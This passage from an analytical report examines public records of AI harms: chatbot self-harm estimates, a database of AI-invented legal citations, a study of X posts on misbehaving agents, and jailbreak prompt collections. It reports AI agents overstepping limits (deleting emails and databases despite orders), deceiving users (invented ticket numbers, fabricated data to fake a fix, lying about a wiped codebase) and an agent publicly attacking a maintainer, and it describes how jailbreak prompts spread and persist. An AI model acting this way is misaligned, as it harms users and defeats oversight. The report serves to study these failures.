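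Annual totals also hide changes within a year. The paper's assumptions give about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in the United States in January 2024 and, if use grew steadily, roughly 150,000 by July 2025. By December the estimate had fallen to about 29,000, slightly below the January 2024 figure, although there were seven times as many users. Someone who saw only the yearly figures would think the problem was still growing. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a year.

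*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach to dividing incidents by usage. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which needs such a rate to set prices. The incident index combines AIID entries, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, while the usage index combines numbers of users, messages, computation and corporate spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year and usage grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by more than 80% over the period. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data sources.

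This check is limited because leaving out a source does not help if the others have the same fault. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the AIID is growing as AI failures become routine and less newsworthy. Growing underreporting would by itself make the ratio fall. The index also combines harms that happened with Anthropic's account bans, which may represent harms prevented. Results vary greatly depending on which measures are used. AIID entries per dollar of corporate AI spending fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level in two years. OpenAI's content-moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell only to 87.5% of their 2024 level in one year, and this is the only comparison in which both numbers come from the same provider.

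### Children in the record

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, gathered 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AIID. Where the reports allowed it, they labelled each incident with one type of harm to an individual child. They labelled 69 incidents "self-harm".

That number leaves out some of the worst cases. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and the study's worked example classifies his death as "loss of life". Anyone who wanted a total for suicide and self-harm would have to go back through the incidents. The researchers removed duplicates but warn that databases may still list related events separately. About 86% of the incidents come from the monitor in which Mengesha and colleagues found many repeats.

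The most common type of harm to an individual child was sexualisation, with 316 incidents. Jiao and colleagues caution that the count reflects only what reaches the public. Emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up in private and rarely produces an event that a journalist could report, so it is probably much more common than it appears in the data.

Every incident in the study reached the databases through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none includes a child's own account. Adults decide which harms to children count as serious, and a child who is ashamed of a relationship with a chatbot, or still attached to it, is unlikely to tell them. The sources are also mostly in English. The databases do include a case from Almendralejo in Spain, where students made fake nude images of classmates, but Reuters, an international news agency, had covered it. The researchers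 did not record countries, so they cannot measure how many other places are missing.

### Records kept by people who were harmed

In March 2025 a relative of Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, entered a psychiatric hospital after weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. The relative believed he had created a conscious AI capable of love. Patriquin (2025) reports in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* that Brisson then wrote two questionnaires and sent them to more than 100 people who had posted about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit. Ten replied in the first week, and six of those replies described hospitalisations or deaths.

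Brisson then founded the Human Line Project, a support group that also collects cases. Its staff and volunteers search online forums for stories and send questionnaires to the people affected or to their friends and relatives. They ask whether the person has lost a job or been in hospital, whether they believe the AI is alive, and how their behaviour has changed. By late November 2025 the group had documented more than 240 cases. Brisson and a colleague had paid for the work with $65,000 of their savings.

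The project can record harms that no newspaper has covered, including slow ones such as a person's withdrawal from family. But it relies heavily on people attributing the harm to a chatbot, because a case usually starts with a post by someone who already blames one. People who still believe their chatbot are unlikely to answer a questionnaire about delusions, although a worried relative may answer for them.

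Outsiders can check little of this. Patriquin mentions no comparison of the questionnaires with medical records. A CNN reporter's team joined the group's chat server and heard about hospitalisations and divorces, but CNN said it "has not independently confirmed these stories". According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, the group began vetting applicants after trolls disrupted early meetings. Vetting protects members and may keep out some hoaxes, but it makes the record less public than an incident database.

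The best check so far covers a small part of the material. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines full chat logs from 19 users. Some came from the researchers' own survey and others from the Human Line Project, with identifying details already removed. Journalists had investigated several of the cases and corroborated events that the logs described. The researchers read the transcripts and used a language model to label all 391,562 messages. The model flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts. Two researchers reviewed each one and confirmed 69.

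The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of those 69 cases, and did neither in about 44%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Mengesha and colleagues assumed a failure rate of 60% for most of the same period. The 44% and 60% figures are only loosely comparable, because the first comes from a few people who had reported harm and the second from test conversations. But the logs show directly what chatbots wrote to real people in distress, which news stories and counts of entries usually don't.

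Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these 19 people are not a representative sample, and the logs do not show how common such conversations are. Language again affected who was included, because the researchers kept 19 logs and excluded eight that were not in English. The people who submitted those eight had noticed a harm, blamed a chatbot, and saved and shared the evidence, but they do not appear in the results.

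The OECD's incident monitor soon listed the study as a single incident, *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), although it covered 19 users, including at least one who died by suicide. Some of them had already appeared in prominent news stories, so the monitor may also include them in other entries. Adding up its entries can therefore both undercount and double-count people.

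Lawyers also hold records of chatbot harms. Meetali Jain, who runs the Tech Justice Law Project, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that around 250 people had contacted the organisation about such harms since May 2024. They described suicide and self-harm, but also lost sleep and emotional dependency. Adding these 250 people to the Human Line Project's 240 cases could count some people twice, because the Human Line Project refers people to Jain. Michigan Public (2026) reported roughly 200 members in the support group, but that count includes friends and family.

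The Human Line Project's record has had its clearest effect in the courts. Allan Brooks, an Ontario man, spent three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT and became convinced that he had found a formula that could bring down the world's financial systems. Brisson saw his posts on Reddit, sent him a questionnaire and later referred him to Jain. In November, Jain's organisation and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought seven cases against OpenAI, including Brooks's. Each step from public post to lawsuit can be traced, which is rare for records of this kind. By November Brooks had become the project's first employee, so one of the people running the record is also suing the company it concerns. Brisson openly wants the courts, and eventually governments, to force changes in how chatbots treat people.

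The evidence that the project influenced regulators or companies is weaker. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Moore and colleagues report the letter but do not link it to the project. OpenAI had announced changes in August to how ChatGPT handles distress, and Character.AI later said it would end open-ended roleplay for users under 18. Both announcements followed heavy press coverage of teenagers' deaths, whereas many of the project's best-known cases involve adults with delusions.

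In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over its logs, which could give outsiders evidence that questionnaires cannot. But many cases end before a court decides what happened. Mengesha and colleagues cite a report from January 2026 that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. A settlement may compensate a family, but it doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused the death.

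## The database of court filings with AI-invented citations

Courts have ruled on AI-invented legal citations in more than 2,000 cases, whereas lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm often end without a finding. Lawyers and litigants cite earlier judgments to support their arguments. When they ask a language model for supporting judgments, it may invent one, with a plausible name, court and page number, or attribute an invented quotation to a real one. Courts call these inventions hallucinations.

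The first case to attract wide attention was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, hoped the publicity would deter other lawyers, but by May 2025 he was calling that hope naive.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, began counting cases of AI-invented citations in court filings in April 2025. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), he was discussing the limits of language models in law when he realised there was little data on hallucinations. He has no privileged access to AI companies' logs, but he hardly needs it because many court decisions are public.

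### Which cases qualify

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database includes only decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, which he calls "a judgment call on my part". He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

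He gets cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to help extract and tag the details. Each entry gives the court, the date, the kind of party who used the AI, the tool if identified, the type of material the AI invented and the outcome.

In *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, The Decoder reported an early count of 129 cases from 12 countries. By late November 2026 the database had 2,334. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October, when it had 2,184 entries, and found that 1,492 (68%) came from the United States and the rest from dozens of other countries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries, lawyers for 587, and others, such as judges and expert witnesses, for the remaining 20 or so.

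Charlotin told Robert that he covers American courts especially well, since their records are easier to get at than those of other countries. The 68% figure is therefore poor evidence that American litigants are more careless than others.

### From a reply brief to a fine

One entry concerns *Fletcher v. Experian*, which began as an identity theft claim and reached the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The trial court had ordered the claimant's lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 of their opponents' legal fees for suing without a proper investigation, and the lawyer and firm appealed. Heather Hersh, another lawyer at the firm, signed the reply brief, filed around September 2025.

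On 18 December the court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, and ordered Hersh to explain how she had checked the brief. The brief attributed several of the invented quotations to *Fox v. Vice*, a real Supreme Court decision. It also said another ruling had reversed a sanction that the ruling had upheld.

Hersh answered that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges didn't believe her and asked more questions. She then named several legal websites, and the court searched the case summaries on three of them but didn't find the quotations. Two other products on her list, Casetext and vLex, use generative AI. She now admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court also rejected that explanation.

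On 6 January 2026 the court overturned the order to pay the fees, so the firm won its appeal despite the false quotations. On 18 February the court ordered Hersh to pay $2,500. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

### What a court's finding proves

Entries like this one are more reliable than entries based on press reports. Anyone with access to the right legal database can check whether a judgment exists, and a judge can demand an explanation from the person who cited it. That person has a chance to reply before the court decides.

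It is often clearer that a citation is false than that AI invented it. Vaquill found that 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the tool as "Implied". In one Charlotin entry, a bankruptcy court in Georgia could not find a case that a debtor had cited and noted that it might be an AI hallucination. That is a reasonable guess, but people also made up citations before chatbots existed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example from 2009.

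A few early entries fit the rules loosely. One, from Manchester in May 2023, relies on a report in the *Law Society Gazette*, and Charlotin notes that it is unclear whether there was a formal decision. Another concerns a Brazilian lawyer who filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT rather than an invented citation.

### Errors that never reach the database

An invented citation enters the database only if somebody notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. If an opponent spots the error and the lawyer quietly withdraws the brief, Charlotin may have no decision to record.

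The number of cases depends heavily on the definition, and other British counts use different ones. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a police officer prompted Microsoft's Copilot for a "tear-jerking" victim statement that would achieve the highest sentence (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026). Charlotin's rules would exclude that case unless Copilot had also invented something.

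False claims about real cases are harder to catch than fake cases, because a reader who looks up the citation will find a real case. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

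Software can find some of these errors. Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added some AI-written case summaries, and asked models to find the errors. With search tools, OpenAI's GPT-5 found 84.4% of them, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. It found barely half of the incorrect page references, partly because free collections of judgments often lack the official page numbers. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, raised fewer false alarms but found only 62.8% of the errors.

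Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal by Oliver Roberts to legally require American courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would capture decisions missing from Charlotin's database, but it would still leave out errors that judges don't notice.

### Whether the number of cases is falling

The database has 462 decisions from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to late November, according to Robert. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

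The recent figures will probably rise, because he finds some decisions late. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and Robert's article of 23 November, but it contained only 117 decisions from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were for older decisions. The third quarter has only 86 fewer cases than the first, so late additions could remove much of the difference. Courts also take time to rule, about five months in Hersh's case.

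The annual total is still rising. Of the 2,203 cases then in the database, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) counts 1,264 from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined. As with the entries about chatbots and self-harm, wider use or better detection could explain the growth.

Liu and colleagues measured the error rate separately by giving the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted those that matched no real case or gave the wrong case name. The error rate was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. American entries in the database involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 207 in 2025. Since the 2025 models made far fewer errors per citation than the early ones, most of that growth must have come from greater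 use, better detection or both.

Even a low rate of invented citations can affect many briefs. If a brief has 20 citations, each with the same independent chance *p* of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. That is over 99% when *p* is 25%, about 74% when it is 6.57% and about 22% when it is 1.23%. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations in each document, which offsets some of the improvement.

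They concluded that the problem would not correct itself as models improved. The decline in the quarterly figures is evidence against that, but their experiment tested models only up to GPT-5.1, so it cannot show whether the models of 2026 caused the decline.

Evidence on AI use is patchy. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The survey does not cover people representing themselves, who make up most of the American entries. Detection is even harder to measure, although judges who have read about *Mata* presumably have more reason to look up an unfamiliar case.

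Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) counts about 955 documented hallucination cases among roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. The right comparison would be with the number of filings people prepared with AI, which nobody knows. Clio sells legal software, so it has an interest in reassuring lawyers about AI.

### What courts and bar associations did

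Judges and bar associations use the database. In *Fletcher*, Elrod cited its count of 239 American cases involving lawyers as evidence that the problem was getting worse. Langham's (2026) article for the Maryland State Bar Association took all its statistics from the database. Charlotin himself draws a calmer conclusion than Elrod, telling Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

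Its influence on court rules is harder to establish. Courts were already discussing the problem before the database existed. The Fifth Circuit had proposed making filers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that existing rules were sufficient. Florida has since changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, California's state bar has proposed a similar duty for lawyers, and Texas has proposed that signing a filing should count as a statement that its citations are not fabricated.

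Penalties vary widely. Of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and an order to pay money in 158. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38. These amounts include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and imposed a six-month suspension from practice before it. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, only reminded a lawyer to take care, although one judge wanted sanctions. New York's state judges have not imposed large fines on non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

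### Users answer, providers mostly don't

Courts hold users accountable because users sign and file the documents. The company whose model invented a citation is usually not a party to the case. The judge has little reason to question the company and often doesn't know which one it was. In 466 of the 587 American lawyer entries (79%), the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Among the 117 that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

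The users held to account are often those with the fewest resources. Riana Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American lawyer cases from the database for Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or small firms. Pfefferkorn also discussed people who represent themselves with free or cheap AI tools, and called it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed by them", in a passage quoted by Willison. Self-represented people are also less likely to catch the errors, because they generally lack subscriptions to commercial legal databases. In Canada, however, a free public database covers all the courts, and one tribunal said that checking a citation takes only a simple search.

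Paying for a specialist tool does not remove the risk. A study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Lawyers may also misunderstand what they have bought. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that State Farm's outside counsel filed seven fake citations after a lawyer wrongly believed that an AI platform checked citations and was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription.

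Some makers of legal tools have changed their advertising. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin compared vendors' past and present marketing and concluded that most had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly. This is a modest response, since a company can tone down a promise without improving its product. Charlotin also has a commercial interest here, because he offers PelAIkan, a citation checker he developed from the database. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) notes that PelAIkan has paid plans.

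One lawsuit does target a provider. After a court refused to reopen a woman's disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life, she used ChatGPT to draft a new complaint and 44 further filings. Several of these cited cases that did not exist, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life Sues OpenAI Unlicensed Law Practice 2026* (2026). In March 2026 Nippon Life sued OpenAI, seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. It alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence, led the woman to breach a settlement and helped her to abuse the court process. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* describes the suit as apparently one of the first to directly accuse an AI company of unauthorised legal practice. However, the plaintiff is the user's opponent, and most of its complaint does not depend on the invented citations.

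## Chat transcripts posted on X as evidence of misbehaving agents

AI agents are programs that edit files, send emails or run other software for their users. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, usually only the user sees it happen, and databases that rely on news stories seldom record it. A screenshot posted on X is therefore often the only public evidence of such a failure, although no judge decides whether it is genuine.

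Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, tried to turn such posts into a systematic record. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project. They had no access to any AI company's logs. They looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that an AI system works towards something its users or makers did not intend and conceals it. They also collected behaviour with only one of these features, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

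They call each case an incident whether or not it did any harm, so some of their incidents are only hazards as this report has used the term so far. They found that the AIID had recorded only a small fraction of these cases.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

To enter the collection, a post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and include either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The researchers used more than 1,000 keywords for misbehaviour, most of them variations on 175 basic terms. These terms ranged from technical ones, such as "reward hacking", to ordinary words such as "problem", "plan" and "mess". The search found 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

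An inexpensive language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, or 5.4%. The study's abstract calls these "transcripts", but a post with any image and a description that sounded worrying could reach this stage.

Next, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including its images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers told it to choose the lower score and assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and to mark down jokes, advertisements, jailbreaks and behaviour the user had deliberately provoked. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and an innocent explanation had to be less plausible. The evidence could still be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.

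The last step was to remove duplicates. Software grouped posts with similar descriptions, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The study describes an additional "manual review" of groups of three or more posts, but its software list names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for this. That left 698 incidents. One case, in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop, produced 112 of the 895 posts.

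Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so about three quarters are subject to at least one of the reservations that come with that score. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, rejected the change, and the agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which contained no explicit direction to do anything like this.

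Other cases were closer to everyday dishonesty. Grok, xAI's chatbot, told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. A coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault and invented data to make the fix look successful. Most of the damage was small or reversible, but one agent managing a cryptocurrency fund gave a stranger tokens worth about $270,000. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that incompetence may explain the most harmful cases better than hidden goals.

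### Share links and screenshots

A share link opens a copy of the conversation on the chatbot provider's own website. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that nobody can doctor or fake these links, and they are at least much harder to forge than a screenshot. They also tend to show more of the conversation, so a reader can check whether the user had asked the chatbot to play a villain. But a link may not show standing instructions that the user saved elsewhere, and it doesn't prove that the chatbot's statements about its own actions are true.

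A screenshot is easier to fake than a share link, since anyone can alter the text on a web page before taking the picture. Cropping out the message that provoked the behaviour is even easier. However, agents often work in command lines and coding tools, where there may be no conversation to link to. The researchers recommend prioritising share links in future. This would make the record more reliable, but the record could then cover more chatbots and fewer of the agents that can do the most damage.

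Even a complete and genuine transcript can mislead, because the evidence often includes the AI's explanation of its own behaviour. In one case, an agent recommended a design that kept it at the centre of a system, and when the user challenged this, the agent said it had a "control bias". A model that tends to agree with its users might well claim a motive it never had. Researchers have similarly warned that models' written reasoning does not always reflect how they reached an answer.

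The matplotlib case is stronger than most because it doesn't depend on a single screenshot. Shambaugh wrote his own account, the agent's blog post was public, and the agent's owner disclosed its instructions.

### How far the checks go

The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two experts scored each post, and nine language models each scored it three times. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70 on quadratic weighted kappa, the measure MIT used for its incident labels. Of the nine models, Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, at 0.77, and was the most consistent across attempts.

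These results are good, but a test on 52 posts could easily miss a small error rate that would matter in the full study. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas fewer than one in 200 of the posts that Opus 4.6 scored for the study reached the threshold. If it wrongly passed just one in every 1,000 unsuitable posts, about 180 of the 895 would be mistakes.

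The test also measures whether people and models read a post the same way, not whether the post is true. The researchers looked into the background of some cases, and they suggest contacting the original posters when the data will be used for something that requires more certainty. They compare their record to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Individual reports may be wrong, but regulators can use a cluster of them to decide where to look. This comparison is a reasonable defence of using the record as a source of leads, but a weaker defence of its exact total.

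In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) rank users' transcripts among the most promising public evidence of AI systems escaping human control, but conclude that public sources alone cannot detect this with high confidence. Their assessment is not fully independent, because Shaffer Shane advised them.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention in a separate, far shorter catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. That is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that succeeded would be unlikely to appear in any catalogue.

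The same limit applies to the posts on X. Many professional developers also cannot publish their employers' transcripts, and the study's search terms are in English.

### Whether agents misbehaved more often

The study's most striking result is that incidents grew far faster than two comparison series from the same platform. Each "month" here is 32 days.

| Series | First month | Final month | Growth |
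|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts combining AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The rise is much too large to be random variation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues fitted a curve to the daily counts and found growth of about 47% a month. When they allowed for the changing volume of the two kinds of post, the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, which is equivalent to about 27% a month (e^(30 × 0.008) ≈ 1.27). By this estimate, increased discussion accounts for a good part of the rise, but not all.

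The comparison does not account for the number of agents in use. Suppose the first month had 30,000 posts about chatbots, none of which qualified as incidents, and 1,000 about agents, of which 65 did. Then five times as many people start using agents, which fail as often as before. Posts about agents would rise to 5,000 and incidents to 325, but total posts would rise only from 31,000 to 35,000. Incidents would be up fivefold and discussion by 13%, solely because more people were using agents.

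The number of failures may have risen during the study. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all released new models while the study was under way. The new models may have behaved worse than the old ones, or people may have given them more to do.

A change in posting habits would weaken the study's inference more, because the count could rise without any increase in failures. The matplotlib dispute took place early in the final month, and people who read stories like it may learn what to look for and be encouraged to post their own. The comparison series would show a general increase in complaints but could miss a shift towards better-documented ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge all these explanations and say that measuring a model's tendency to scheme would require exposure data, which their method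 cannot provide.

Later figures suggest less steady growth. The project now publishes counts as the Loss of Control Observatory. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 306 incidents for July 2026, up from 158 in June. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn of* (2026) presented the July figure as a record, but the study's final month had 319. July would have had well over 1,000 incidents if growth had continued at 47% a month.

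The record may refer to a different period. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written news item, reports a peak of 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, against 10 a day in the study's final month. It puts the running total at 1,664 by 9 August. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) says a total of more than 1,600 covers 2026 alone, though the count may go back to October 2025. With either start date, the average from mid-March to 9 August was between six and nine a day, lower than at the end of the study. Unless the observatory changed its methods, the steep winter rise had stopped by the summer.

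The jump in July also has several possible causes. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, news broke that month that models had escaped internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other companies, which may have made users more alert. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) repeats the observatory's caution that its counts depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to post. It also reports that the share of incidents with more serious consequences had grown, which is harder to explain by wider use alone.

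*Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a single entry in the OECD's monitor, covers all 306 of July's incidents. The OECD had handled the study of 19 users' chat logs in much the same way.

### What users complain about most

Scheming is a small part of what people say about AI online. Li, Ma and colleagues (*Towards Trustworthy AI*, 2025) studied discussions of seven families of chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in 51 Reddit communities. After filtering, their dataset contained 4,438 top-ranking posts and 48,797 comments on them from November 2022 to June 2025. They used a language model to sort the complaints into seven categories from NIST's AI risk management framework. Its labels matched the researchers' on 87% of a 200-item sample.

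Users most often complained that chatbots got things wrong or didn't work properly, problems that NIST groups under the term "Valid and Reliable". The next most common concerns varied by product. Users associated GPT models more with safety and fairness, Gemini with privacy and Claude with security.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues deliberately excluded most errors of this kind, so their record leaves out the most common complaint. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the Reddit data end four months before the X data begin and over-represent posts that other users liked. Still, they suggest that searching for scheming is a poor way to find out what bothers most users. A chatbot that is wrong slightly too often may never produce a single failure worth a screenshot, and users' private session logs are better suited to measuring that kind of fault.

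### The Replit case

Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose X partly because of a case involving Replit, a company whose AI agent writes software for its customers. In July 2025 the agent wiped a software company's database. The news appeared first on X, and Fortune covered it on 23 July under a headline that included the words "catastrophic failure". A post in the study's data, apparently about the same event, describes the agent deleting a live database with more than 1,200 executives' records during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to the researchers, the attention forced Replit to update its agent.

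This is a plausible example of a public post changing a product. But Replit also had a commercial reason to act, since few customers would keep using a tool that might delete their data. A private complaint from the customer might also have had some effect. The update did not end the problem. In late December another user reported that Replit's agent had wiped a codebase during a test run and lied about it.

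The study also seems to have overcounted the Replit failures. Its software had grouped five posts about Replit together, but the review split them into five separate incidents. The study describes one of these as a later report of the database deletion, another as a follow-up on the wiped codebase, and a third as a round-up of failures by several companies' agents. The posts therefore seem to describe only two Replit failures, and the first happened about three months before the study period began. Any credit for Replit's update belongs to the original post and the press coverage, because the researchers had not yet started collecting posts.

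## Public collections of jailbreak prompts

Most entries in public collections of jailbreak prompts document hazards rather than incidents. Anyone with an account can check an entry by trying the prompt and seeing whether the model still refuses, whereas someone who doubts a screenshot of a misbehaving agent usually can't repeat the event. But anyone who wants the forbidden answer can use the prompt too, which is why people disagree about whether these collections should be public.

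### JailbreakChat and its votes

Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, started the website JailbreakChat in early 2023. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added some of his own. Visitors could upload more. According to Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, prompts went on the site after a brief vetting, and logged-in users voted them up if they worked and down if they didn't. The site ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes.

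A net vote adds up users' reports of success since the prompt first appeared. It also depends on how many people saw the prompt, and prompts at the top of the list were presumably seen the most. Users could change their votes, but someone who had lost interest in a prompt had little reason to return when it stopped working.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 upvotes and 100 downvotes when the developer patches the model against it. Over the next month, it gets 20 more upvotes and 300 more downvotes. Its net vote is still 620, so it ranks above a new prompt that works but has only 200 net votes.

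Piet and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at how the votes changed. They assumed that novices choose a prompt with a probability proportional to its net vote, and that experienced users choose in proportion to how fast its net vote is rising. If the site held only the two prompts in the example, novices would pick the patched one about 76% of the time (620/820), while experienced users would never pick it because its net vote is falling.

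Piet and colleagues write that the site was maintained until 2024, but Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Anything Now* that it stopped updating after May 2023. Both could be right if people kept voting after new prompts stopped arriving, in which case the ranking would have become steadily less reliable.

### How prompts spread

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit communities, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mostly on users' tags and then reviewing the results by hand.

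Most contributors seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept working on them for more than 100 days, and the most prolific posted 36 over about eight months.

Software sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups with similar wording. The larger groups usually began on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later, so a developer who watched only websites would often have seen them three weeks late. Websites became the main source in September 2023 and supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks in the following months. Two of the larger groups appeared on only one site.

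### How long prompts kept working

Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted and tried each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups. They repeated the tests on two later versions of GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT.

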